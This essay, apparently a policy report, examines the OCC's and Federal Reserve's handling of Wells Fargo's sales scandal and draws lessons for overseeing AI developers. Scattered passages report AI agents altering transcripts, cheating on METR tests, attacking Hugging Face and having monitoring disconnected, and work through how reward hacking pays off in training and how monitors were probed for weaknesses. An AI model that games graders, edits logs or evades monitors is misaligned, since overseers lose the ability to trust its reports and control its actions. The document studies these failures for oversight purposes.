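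The OCC's team could not show when it had learned of the October article, and after the December article it deferred sales practices to the next year's plan. Officials told Treasury OIG that newspapers often publish such articles about banks, that the press often doesn't have all the facts, and that the OCC rarely changes course over press allegations.

The officials had a point, since an agency that rewrote its plan after every critical article would be letting journalists set its priorities. But they seem to have considered only believing the article or carrying on as planned, when they could have checked some new accounts at a few branches. Examiners had planned to test customer complaints during a 2013 examination of unfair practices, but dropped the test because the bank was late in handing over its case notes. The OCC sent out the examination's results in January 2014, after both articles,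 without having done the test.

Mike Feuer, the Los Angeles city attorney, did follow up, suing Wells Fargo on 4 May 2015. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. sues Wells Fargo, alleging ‘unlawful and fraudulent conduct’* (2015) quotes him telling the paper that its work was "the catalyst for ours". After the suit, OCC examiners say, they immediately began examining sales practices across the bank, and the OCC issued five MRAs within 53 days. They had taken 14 months to begin an examination after the December 2013 article, which made many of the same allegations. By May 2015 the OCC also had its February findings, but the suit was much harder to ignore than the article.

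If overseers respond fastest to publicized reports, people without a lawyer or a reporter will wait longest. Siham El-Dahan, a business banker, told the paper that she had asked the bank's human-relations department for help and written to its directors and chief executive. She said she got no reply to the letters. The bank fired her two weeks before the article about the suit appeared. She called the firing retaliation, while the bank attributed it to a customer's loan default.

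### Whistleblower cases at the OCC

The OCC directly received 14 whistleblower cases about sales over four and a half years, too few for volume to explain why eight of them had no documents on file. The unit that received complaints passed whistleblower cases to the lawyers and examiners who were supposed to resolve them, but the large-bank office had no checkpoints to make sure anyone did.

The OCC began to change this in September 2016 by setting up a separate telephone queue for whistleblowers and taking their accounts over the phone. Staff had previously directed callers to an online form. In May 2017 the OCC made one office responsible for recording and following up each case. Staff now have 30 days to close a case, and officials told the auditors that they close most cases in time. Analysts also check written complaints every month for trends.

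A 30-day deadline should stop cases from disappearing, but an examiner can meet it by asking the bank, getting a reasonable answer and closing the file. The auditors checked documents describing the new process rather than a sample of closed cases, which would have been stronger evidence.

### A test that doesn't depend on management

An overseer can act on an outside report without believing it. A usable standard would require the overseer to test any specific report and record the result, without letting management select or interpret the evidence. Under that standard, the OCC would not have had to decide whether the *Los Angeles Times* was right before testing its report.

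Suppose a banker had phoned the OCC in January 2014 to say that colleagues were opening accounts without permission and funding them with the customers' own money. The official taking the call would separate what she had seen from what she had only heard, and ask how to recognise one of the accounts. If the bank had just fired her, the official would note that as a reason to look for other evidence. A named person would be responsible for the case and have a deadline.

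The owner would look for corroboration before contacting the bank, starting with other whistleblower cases and the EthicsLine summaries. Two recent California lawsuits, one by an employee and one by a customer, also alleged that staff had opened accounts or credit lines without authorisation. The owner should check whether such sources are independent, because two strangers who describe the same practice before anyone has published it are better evidence than ten people who have read the same article.

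Transaction testing comes next, and the *Statement of Facts* shows what an examiner could have looked for. Millions of accounts had received a transfer of exactly the minimum opening amount from another account and then had no further activity. Millions of customer records contained a Wells Fargo email address, a generic phone number, a branch address, or an employee's home address. The examiner would search for these patterns in raw records from 20 branches, requesting that many to avoid identifying the whistleblower.

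She would then pick ten suspicious accounts at random and contact the customers, using the details on an older account in case those on the newer one were false. If a third of the suspicious accounts were unauthorised, a sample of ten would miss all of them less than 2% of the time. Without the search, at the rate of one in fifty that the bank's outside firm later flagged, she would have to draw about 150 new accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

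The bank would still hold the records, so the test would not be completely independent. But a manager would have to falsify thousands of entries to defeat it, which is much riskier than giving a reassuring answer. At an AI developer, where METR found that agents had altered some transcripts, the overseer would want logs that the agents could not edit.

To close the case, the owner would mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or untested, and cite the evidence. Someone outside the team that examines the bank would sign the record. An untested claim would need a reason and a new date, so the examiners in 2013 could not have dropped their test just because the bank was late. The bank could explain itself once the results were in. If all ten customers had wanted their accounts, the OCC would have lost a few days.

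### How often outside reports turn out to be right

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed them. Employees exposed about 17%, the media about 13%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 7%. That is a good reason for regulators to listen to outsiders. But the study included only frauds that somebody had already uncovered, so its figures don't show how many accusations are false, which an overseer needs to know when deciding whether to run a test.

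Wells Fargo's cases give a rough idea of how often reports of misconduct are right. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation over sales practices and fired more than 5,300, or nearly one for every four referred. Thousands more resigned or received a lesser punishment. But some referrals came from monitoring rather than complaints, and suspicions are more likely to be right at a bank where misconduct is widespread.

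The same suspicion would often have been wrong at other banks. After the scandal, the OCC reviewed sales practices at large and midsize banks besides Wells Fargo. In January 2018, when the review was nearly finished, Comptroller Joseph Otting told senators that it had found isolated cases of unauthorised accounts but no systemic problem (Cocheo, *OCC fires back at Senate critics*).

Testing outside reports can be worthwhile even if most reveal nothing serious. If one report in twenty reveals something serious and a first test of each report takes three staff-days, the overseer spends 60 staff-days per serious finding. A bank examination with a dozen people working for six weeks takes 360 staff-days.

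### Legal protection for people who report AI dangers

Employees will report less if they expect to lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53 (text on FindLaw) protects some of them. A "covered employee" may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

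The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the California law. The law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court may have to decide who that includes. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation of law. The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, though developers often use them for safety testing. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers weakened these provisions before Governor Newsom signed the bill.

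SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so an employee who notices only that safety tests are getting shorter may have no catastrophic risk to report. She would have a better case if the shorter tests violated the company's published framework, but whether they do depends on how precisely the company wrote it. The statute also does not list journalists among the people she may safely tell, although the public learned about Wells Fargo through journalists.

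Even when the law protects whistleblowers, someone competent must receive their reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, and Ganz and Koch cite research that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

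In the European Union, the AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. The office normally promises feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Reports about breaches of the AI Act came under the EU's general protection against retaliation on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office began enforcing the act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Any person or organisation can also use a complaint tool, described in CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Three months is a long time in this field, where OpenAI's agents went from the first warning signs to attacking Hugging Face in about six weeks.

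US federal law has no equivalent yet. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice their lost pay. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argues for the bill on the grounds that AI companies allegedly use severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage current and former employees from speaking.

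### An allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company's published framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

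OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, had read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

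The dispute contains three claims. Anyone can read the framework and argue about what it required. Whether the model could work alone for long periods should be tested by people OpenAI did not choose. Whether the safeguards were in place has to be checked in company records, which the Midas Project could not see but a supervisor could have checked within days. The public has no way of knowing whether the attorney general checked them. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the Hugging Face hack and under other laws. An office that can't discuss individual cases could at least publish how many outside reports it tested each year and how many it confirmed.

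State officials have been much more willing than the OCC was to act on press reports. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to the company and quoted reporting based on unnamed insiders. One passage was about monitoring systems that had been disconnected in earlier tests. In another, four people said that evaluations produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The attorneys general acted promptly, but they described OpenAI's conduct as "misconduct" from the start. They also raised the matter with OpenAI's management, whose answers would still need checking against the logs.

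### False claims, secrets and too many reports

People who report misconduct often have motives of their own. The former Los Angeles banker who described the falsified phone numbers had lost his job for allegedly cheating, and he admitted opening accounts that customers didn't need. A rival may want to delay a competitor's model, and a campaign group may want attention. These motives justify demanding more corroboration before an expensive investigation, but they matter little when a supervisor can cheaply check records that the accuser can't influence.

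An overseer can also face a doubtful accusation. In January 2018 seven senators claimed that the OCC had not acted on the recommendations of its Wells Fargo review. Otting replied with a table of completion dates and said that eight of the nine were finished. He answered the claim without disputing the senators' motives, although the table was OCC management's own account.

Confidential evidence is harder to handle, because a whistleblower at an AI developer may hold details of a security flaw that an overseer can't safely circulate, and it is unfair to penalise a company over evidence it never sees. The overseer can avoid much of this problem by using the tip only to decide where to look and basing its finding on the company's own records, which the company can see and contest. Protecting the source is more difficult when only four people ran the evaluation. Regularly asking every team for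 the same files would make the source somewhat harder to identify.

The number of reports could become a serious problem for AI overseers. The EU's complaint tool is open to everyone, and anyone can now have a chatbot write a plausible complaint. At three staff-days each, 200 reports a year would occupy about three people, and 2,000 would occupy 27. The overseer would have to group duplicates and start with first-hand accounts that records could confirm or refute. It should also test a few of the remaining reports at random to find out whether its sorting was discarding good ones.

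## Can an inspector judge what staff and models are rewarded for?

An overseer can learn from outside reports that employees are cheating, but to stop the cheating, somebody also has to find out what they gain by it. Carrie Tolstedt gave an assurance that Wells Fargo capped branch incentive pay at 10% to 20% of cash pay. Even if the bank applied the cap strictly, a branch employee stood to lose more than incentive pay by missing a target. Her assurance seemed to settle the question because few people would risk their careers for a bonus that small.

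### How eight products became a daily quota

Tolstedt and her head of planning turned the goal of eight products per household into yearly sales plans, which managers passed down to every region and branch. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). A law firm carried out the investigation for the board's independent directors and interviewed 100 people. Tolstedt declined to take part, so the findings about her reasoning come from emails and other people.

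Daily "Motivator" reports ranked districts by sales, and scorecards showed each employee's progress against the plan. In Arizona, managers held several calls a day about sales, and the region rose from last to first in the bank's rankings within two years. Other regional leaders went there to study its methods. Every January the bank raised its daily targets for a campaign called "Jump into January", and bankers often held back December accounts so they would count towards it.

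The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But after 2010, the bank also tied performance ratings to the sales goals. Promotions regularly went to the best sellers. Witnesses said managers sometimes transferred or dismissed people for missing their goals, although the investigators could not establish how many.

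Suppose a banker earns $30,000 a year in cash, including a $6,000 bonus, the most that a 20% cap allows. If missing her target also raises her chance of losing her job by 20 percentage points, and she would need a year to find another, that added risk costs her another $6,000 on average. The figures are invented, but they explain why the cap did so little, since it limited the bonus but not the threat of losing the job.

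Employees' explanations support this. The law firm read 1,341 files on people who had left after investigations into sales misconduct. These employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses, though this may be partly self-serving, since pressure is a better excuse than greed. Many accused their branch managers of encouraging the misconduct. Only nine files contained an accusation that a district manager, one level higher, had explicitly ordered it, so an examiner looking for an order from senior people would have found almost no evidence of one.

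Some Wells Fargo staff saw that the sales goals were a problem. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators recommended abolishing sales goals for employees, but nobody acted on this, according to Lincoln Daily News' *'Best banker in America'* (2017). In 2012 a team led by the branch division's personnel staff told Tolstedt's deputies that the rating system was driving misconduct by making employees fear for their jobs. The team advised them to stop raising the goals, and the deputies lowered them slightly for 2013.

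### The OCC's reviews of pay

The OCC's examiners were suspicious of the sales goal as early as September 2010, when they wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks it created. Over the next four years they reviewed pay at the bank four times but did not test how it affected branch staff.

OCC examiners planned a 66-day review for July 2011. It would have covered pay below executive level, using either a company-wide survey or a risk-based sample. The OCC's reviewers later found that OCC managers had delayed the review and replaced it with a 20-day examination of whether the bank's internal auditors were covering pay. The resulting letter contained no conclusions about pay. A second review, in 2012, relied mainly on interviews with the bank's managers, its auditors' conclusions and earlier work by the Federal Reserve.

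In 2013 examiners sensibly planned to review the cross-selling strategy and the incentive plan together. The bank gave them a PowerPoint presentation on the plan. The examiners decided the plan was too complex for the few staff they had, reviewed it at a "high level" and put off further testing until fiscal year 2015. In January 2014 they nevertheless wrote to the bank that they had found no feature that would encourage aggressive selling, though they disclosed how limited their review was. But a plan like the one in 2012, which paid more than three times as much for 13 sales a day as for nine, plainly had such a feature.

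The 2014 review came closest to looking at effects. Examiners concluded that the design of the bank's pay programmes met the "spirit" of the OCC's expectations, but they found that too few employees had received poor ratings or lost pay after serious risk events, and issued an MRA about it. Their letter did not name the events, but a bank report that an examiner later gave to the OCC's reviewers listed branch sales violations among them. The examiners had asked why so few people lost pay after such events, but not whether the pay programmes had helped cause them. A few months later, the bank's heads of risk and personnel recommended no pay cuts for 2014 over sales practices.

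In November 2014 the OCC issued standards for large banks that, according to Treasury OIG, called for them to prohibit incentive pay that encouraged inappropriate risks by being excessive or that could lead to material financial loss. Incentive pay of $250 a quarter was not excessive, and the loss on each false account was tiny. An examiner could have applied the standards conscientiously and still approved Wells Fargo's incentive plan.

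### What a proper test would involve

An inspector would start with the targets and how many people reach them. Wells Fargo's 50/50 plans, which half the regions were expected to miss, were a warning because such targets put many people under pressure. They don't prove cheating, since some companies set ambitious targets and forgive those who fall short.

The distribution of results is more informative. If staff invent sales to earn a bonus, results should bunch just above the level that earns it. If 400 bankers have averages very close to that level, we would normally expect about 200 on each side, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. Finding 260 just above it would be six standard deviations more than expected, which luck would not explain. But bunching only shows that the target is changing behaviour, because an honest banker may also make an extra call when she is close to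 a bonus, or hold back a real account until it counts towards one.

An inspector needs a measure of quality to tell whether behaviour is getting worse. Wells Fargo tracked the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. From 2008 onwards, it was also lower each January, when the targets went up, than in the average month. January customers may differ somewhat from others, but a comparison like this would still have justified a full investigation. The bank's headline number, products per household, would not have helped. The investigators calculated that leaving out every unfunded account would have changed it by at most 0.02.

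Quality measures also become less reliable once rewards depend on them. At one point, bankers got credit for a new account only if it had $100 in it, and some met this requirement by moving the customer's own money. The bank's head for Arizona told a manager to keep his branches above the bank's 87.5% minimum for funded accounts, but warned him about the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%.

To find out what happens to people who miss their goals, the inspector could take everyone who fell just short in one quarter and compare their careers a year later with those of people who just reached the goal. The two groups are probably similar, unless some people reached the goal by cheating. The comparison is therefore least reliable where cheating is common, which is where the inspector most needs it. High turnover would also make it less reliable. At least 30% of the branch division's staff left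 every year from 2011 to 2015, and some who resigned may have expected to be fired.

Dismissals by unit can show where trouble is concentrated, if the inspector adjusts for the size of each unit. California accounted for 28% of the departures over sales misconduct, but per employee it was only one of the five worst states. Across the whole branch division, the bank dismissed about 1% of the workforce for sales violations every year, and that included only the people it had caught. When John Stumpf, then chief executive, learned of the 1% figure in 2013, he mistakenly took it as evidence that nearly everyone else behaved well.

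Confidential interviews could help explain these figures, if the inspector talks to the right people. In 2012 the OCC relied on interviews with management, while several regional leaders were telling Tolstedt's team that the goals were too high and produced accounts nobody used. They might have told an examiner the same in private. Surveys are a poor substitute. Wells Fargo's staff surveys gave positive overall results, which contributed to its leaders' failure to understand the problem. The inspector should also ask for any study the company has done of its own misconduct, such as the 2012 findings on ratings. An examiner with the original 66 days could have done much of this.

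### What AI developers reward

Much less is public about incentives at AI developers. The most direct recent evidence is a memo that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent to staff on 3 December 2026. According to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), Brockman made near-term revenue the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users, and told staff to plan over six months instead of two years. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its revenue was nearly 20% below target. Brockman said the company would still make some long-term bets.

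Revenue is harder to fake than a count of accounts, because a customer has to pay. But the new measure could discourage safety testing, because a test that delays a release by a month reduces revenue within the six months, while the accident it might prevent could come later. Whether staff respond to that incentive depends on how managers treat the person who asks for the extra month. Constantin does not link the new measure to bonuses, reviews or dismissals.

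Anthropic also has revenue targets. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for the company depend on them.

Shares probably matter more to many employees than any bonus. In October 2025 about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The rest received about $8.3 million on average. In *AI liquidity*, Wilson (2026) says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion in total, though that figure may include sales by investors.

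An employee who still holds $8 million of shares loses $80,000 if a delay takes 1% off the company's value. But she would also lose money if the company caused a disaster, and a colleague who has already sold shares can better afford to resign in protest, so equity can also encourage caution or make it easier to object. Equity also differs from a sales quota because no single employee can fake the company's value. An inspector should check whether people who quit or get fired can still sell their shares. If they can't, a manager can make a much stronger threat than anyone in a Wells Fargo branch could.

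Public documents explain who controls a company better than they explain who can delay a launch. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, and the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Replacing a board is a strong power, but it is too slow to help an engineer who wants to delay this week's release for more testing. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause after a severe alert they can't explain is more useful to her, though it covers alerts, not release dates.

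Testimony from employees is thinner still. No large public survey appears to have asked developers' staff about pressure to release models. The insiders quoted after the Hugging Face hack talked about monitoring and workload, and California's claim that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety is an allegation. This is too little to tell whether any AI developer has an incentive problem like Wells Fargo's. An inspector with access could adapt the tests for a bank:

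| At a bank | At an AI developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales targets | Release dates and revenue goals for each team | Managers may praise something other than the written goal |
| Sales bunched just above a bonus threshold | Danger scores bunched just below the level that requires more safeguards | There are too few models for firm statistics |
| Careers of staff who missed targets | Ratings and share grants of staff who asked for a delay | Few may ask, because they expect trouble |
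| Dismissals by branch | Departures by team | People also leave for better offers |
| Interviews with branch staff | Interviews with people who run safety tests | In a small team, managers can guess who said what |

An inspector's most useful single request may be for a list of every release that somebody asked to delay in the past two years. For each one, the list should include the decision, who made it, and the next pay review of the person who asked. If the list is empty, the inspector should find out why nobody asked for a delay.

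### The rewards used in training

AI developers also reward models, in a technical sense. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (often a program or another model) gives each attempt a score, called a reward. The developer's software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like a count of new accounts, the score is a stand-in for what the company wants. If a model can score well without doing the task, training will make that behaviour more likely too.

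Suppose an honest attempt at a very hard task succeeds 5% of the time, while a faked answer gets past the grader 60% of the time. If each apparent success earns one point, honest work earns 0.05 points on average and faking earns 0.6. To make faking the worse choice, the developer has to deduct more than 1.375 points for every fake the grader catches, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.375 = 0.05. If the model then finds a kind of fake that the grader catches only 10% of the time, faking earns about 0.76 points even with that deduction. On an easy task that honest attempts complete 95% of the time, honest work would earn more than the original fake even without a penalty. Giving a model a task it can't do is therefore a bit like giving a region a 50/50 plan it can't meet.

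*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tests. This figure excludes unsuccessful runs, so it isn't the rate of cheating across all runs. If a model succeeds by cheating in one run out of 100 and succeeds honestly in five, cheating accounts for about 17% of its successes. METR was also testing these models rather than training them, so the figure doesn't show whether a developer had rewarded the same behaviour earlier.

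Training records could show an inspector what a model was rewarded for. After an incident, METR wants outside researchers to run AI classifiers over the training data to count similar cases, The Decoder reported. The records could also settle disputes such as one over the Hugging Face hack. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, claims that OpenAI was training models while the agents' message board was active, and that bad behaviour reinforced itself. Somebody with the records could check this commentator's claim.

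Before any incident occurs, an inspector could ask which training tasks no model had ever solved honestly, read the grader's instructions and check a random sample of attempts that scored well. If a sample of 300 contains no cheating, she can be 95% confident that the rate among all high-scoring attempts is below about 1%. But a million such attempts could still include up to 10,000 rewarded cheats, so she should also search directly for known tricks.

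Sales targets and training rewards are only partly comparable. A banker responds to a target because she knows about it, wants the money and fears for her job, while a reward changes a model during training whether or not the model has anything like a desire for it. Bankers can stop faking accounts when the bank drops its targets, but a trained model keeps its habits after the scoring ends, and the developer has to retrain it to remove them. Every copy of the model also has the same habits, whereas misconduct at Wells Fargo varied from branch to branch.

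An investigator can experiment on a model in ways that would be impossible with a bank teller, such as running it thousands of times on solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task. Interviews are less useful, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Its written reasoning may help, but if the developer has penalised the model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating without writing about it.

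### The case for judging results alone

The opposing view is that overseers should judge what a company does and leave pay and training methods to the company. Nobody seems to have argued this in detail for AI developers, but the bank regulators who now want less attention to process reason similarly. The Wells Fargo case offers some support. Most banks cross-sold, and the OCC's later review found no systemic problem at other banks, so a supervisor who treated sales goals as the danger would have suspected many innocent banks. The OCC's reviews of incentives achieved nothing, while anyone could have seen that the share of funded accounts was falling. Officials have no special talent for designing pay plans or training runs, and developers want to keep their training methods secret.

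This is a good argument against letting officials write pay plans, but a weaker one for ignoring incentives, because the people being judged produce the results and know which ones count. At Wells Fargo, employees faked the funding of accounts as well as the accounts themselves. AI developers' records can mislead in a similar way if agents learn to avoid detection. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. A clean record from such a system would be weak evidence on its own that the agents behaved well. An inspector who knows what staff and models are rewarded for can better tell which records to distrust. She also has some chance of acting before a serious accident rather than after one.

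We have limited evidence on how well changing incentives works. The share of funded accounts at Wells Fargo began to recover in 2013 and passed 95% by 2016. Over those years the bank both slowed the growth of its sales goals and policed its staff more closely, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

An overseer can demand a change without designing it. In July 2015 the OCC told Wells Fargo to make sure its incentive programmes did not encourage the alleged misconduct, and left the method to the bank. The bank kept its sales goals for another fourteen months and announced their end five days after the penalties became public.

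## Do growth caps work when management cannot be trusted?

After Wells Fargo ended its sales goals, more scandals surfaced, and the company still had weak controls over many other risks. The Federal Reserve had been sending the bank's holding company confidential letters about these weaknesses since 2013 without success, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing until it fixed them.

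### What the asset cap required

One paragraph of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at their level on 31 December 2017, about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made, the securities it owns and its cash. Wells Fargo already reported its total assets to the Federal Reserve every quarter, so the cap needed no new measure. The cap applied to average assets over two quarters, so the bank could not comply by shrinking for a day when the quarter ended. It could reach $1.98 trillion in one quarter only if it had kept to $1.92 trillion in the quarter before.

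Under the terms announced in the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could continue taking deposits and making loans. It had to replace four directors that year.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to submit two plans within 60 days. One covered how the board would oversee management, including pay and a system for collecting information about risks across the company and reporting it upwards. The other covered legal compliance and operating risks, and had to include tests of whether controls worked. Once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the company had to "adopt and implement" them and have an outside expert review the results by 30 September 2018. The Federal Reserve could reject the expert or the proposed scope of the review, and it would receive the findings. A second outside review would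 check whether the improvements had lasted, but the cap could end before then.

The Federal Reserve faulted Wells Fargo for pursuing sales and growth without building the controls that a company of its size needed. A limit on size addresses that problem directly. It also means the supervisor does not have to argue with management over each fault. For years, managers had told the OCC that a high number of complaints showed a healthy culture and that the complaints system was nearly ready. A figure for total assets leaves much less room for argument, and falsifying an audited balance sheet is far harder than misleading an examiner about sales pressure.

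The cap also shifted the burden of delay from examiners to the bank. When the bank missed a deadline for the complaints system, OCC examiners had to either extend the deadline or confront the bank, and they kept extending it. Under the cap, a missed deadline meant another quarter without growth, and the Federal Reserve did not have to act.

But the cap did almost nothing to directly prevent unauthorised accounts. Even if each of the 3.5 million suspect accounts had held $100, the total would have been $350 million, less than 0.02% of the limit. Much of the money in these accounts came from customers' other accounts at the same bank, so it would not have increased total assets. The cap could only work by putting pressure on management to fix the problems.

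### Seven years at the same size

Wells Fargo expected the growth cap to be brief and its effect to be small. Banking Dive reported that the bank's executives thought they would satisfy the order by the end of 2018. The bank estimated that the cap would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). In the following months, more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them.

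The cap lasted seven years and four months. Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, the assets of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, while Wells Fargo's barely moved (*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*). The cap was evidently holding the bank back by the time it ended. By the end of 2025, Wells Fargo had $2.15 trillion in assets, about 10% above the old limit, and that quarter it grew faster than any of the other seven largest US banking groups (*Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*).

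*Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt) gives the best-known estimate of the cap's cost, $36 billion in lost profit by February 2025. That is twelve times the bank's $3 billion settlement of 2020, and it excludes what the bank spent on repairs. The estimate assumes that without the cap, Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as its main competitors and kept the same profit margins, which a bank with a damaged reputation might not have managed. A mid-2020 estimate of the loss was $4 billion, so if both figures are roughly right, nearly nine-tenths of the loss came after that.

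The cap reduced deposits more clearly than lending. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, found that it caused Wells Fargo to lose deposits equal to 2.2% of the US bank total. In *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025), he said the bank kept households and small customers but gave up large corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks. According to Visbanking's *Wells Fargo regulatory burden eased as 2015 consent order is terminated*, the bank's finance chief said in early 2022 that the cap was not limiting loans.

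Lending suffered when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the government asked banks to arrange emergency loans for small businesses, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could make only $10 billion of them before reaching its growth cap. The Federal Reserve agreed to exclude these loans from the cap. But the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, and by then Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million.

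A limit on size doesn't limit risk, either. In the first year of the cap, Wells Fargo's risk-weighted assets, a standard regulatory measure that gives more weight to assets more likely to lose money, rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of its total assets. The ratio fell at other large banks, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. The increase was small, but a bank that can't grow has a reason to seek more profit from each dollar it holds.

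### Whether the cap caused the repairs

There is little evidence that the cap worked in its first year. Congressional staff from both parties obtained internal records and reached similar conclusions. Democratic staff found that Wells Fargo kept submitting incomplete plans to the Federal Reserve despite repeated feedback, and that key leaders cared more about getting the cap lifted than about fixing the bank's problems. The House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* found that the bank was no closer to complying with its regulators' orders in March 2019 than in 2016. Even so, the board awarded the chief executive, Timothy Sloan, $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus.

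One explanation is that the cap hardly constrained the bank yet. At the end of 2018 the bank had $1.89 trillion in assets, about $60 billion below the limit, though it may have wanted to keep some of that room as a safety margin. A cap puts little pressure on a company that isn't trying to grow past it. The pressure also varied later. More than five years into the cap, Sloan's successor, Charlie Scharf, said it was not a "material limitation" then because of trends in deposits and loan demand (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

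The serious work seems to have begun under Scharf, who took over in late 2019. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risks and spent years mapping its processes. Levitt describes how a manager looked into a customer's complaint and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet, which led to the discovery that the bank had no adequate system to make sure staff processed such deposits quickly. For each repair, an executive had to face a panel that scored the work from 1 to 100. If the score was too low, the executive had to redo parts of the work.

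The cap was only one source of pressure. The OCC and the CFPB also had orders against the bank. Congress held hearings, and at one of them Sloan assured members that the bank was complying with its plans. He resigned two weeks later. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes a statement in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credited management, the board and strict supervision when the cap ended. The cap's effect is hard to separate from that of the other pressures because there is no comparable bank that faced them without a cap.

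An earlier restriction worked quickly. In 2016 the bank twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding it down in an emergency. The Federal Reserve barred the bank from making certain acquisitions and opening new international units, and within months it submitted a version that passed. But the bank only had to rewrite a plan, which is much easier than repairing thousands of processes.

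The cap probably did not make Wells Fargo reform quickly, but it did make it hard for anyone to accept partial reform. In 2013 the OCC had closed its confidential demand for a complaints system before the work was finished, and no customer or investor could have known. The Federal Reserve could not have dropped the cap quietly, because its chair, Jerome Powell, had promised under pressure from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the cap would come off only after a public vote by the full board.

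Wells Fargo submitted the required outside review in about September 2024, six years after the original deadline. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after studying the outside assessments and completing its own (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

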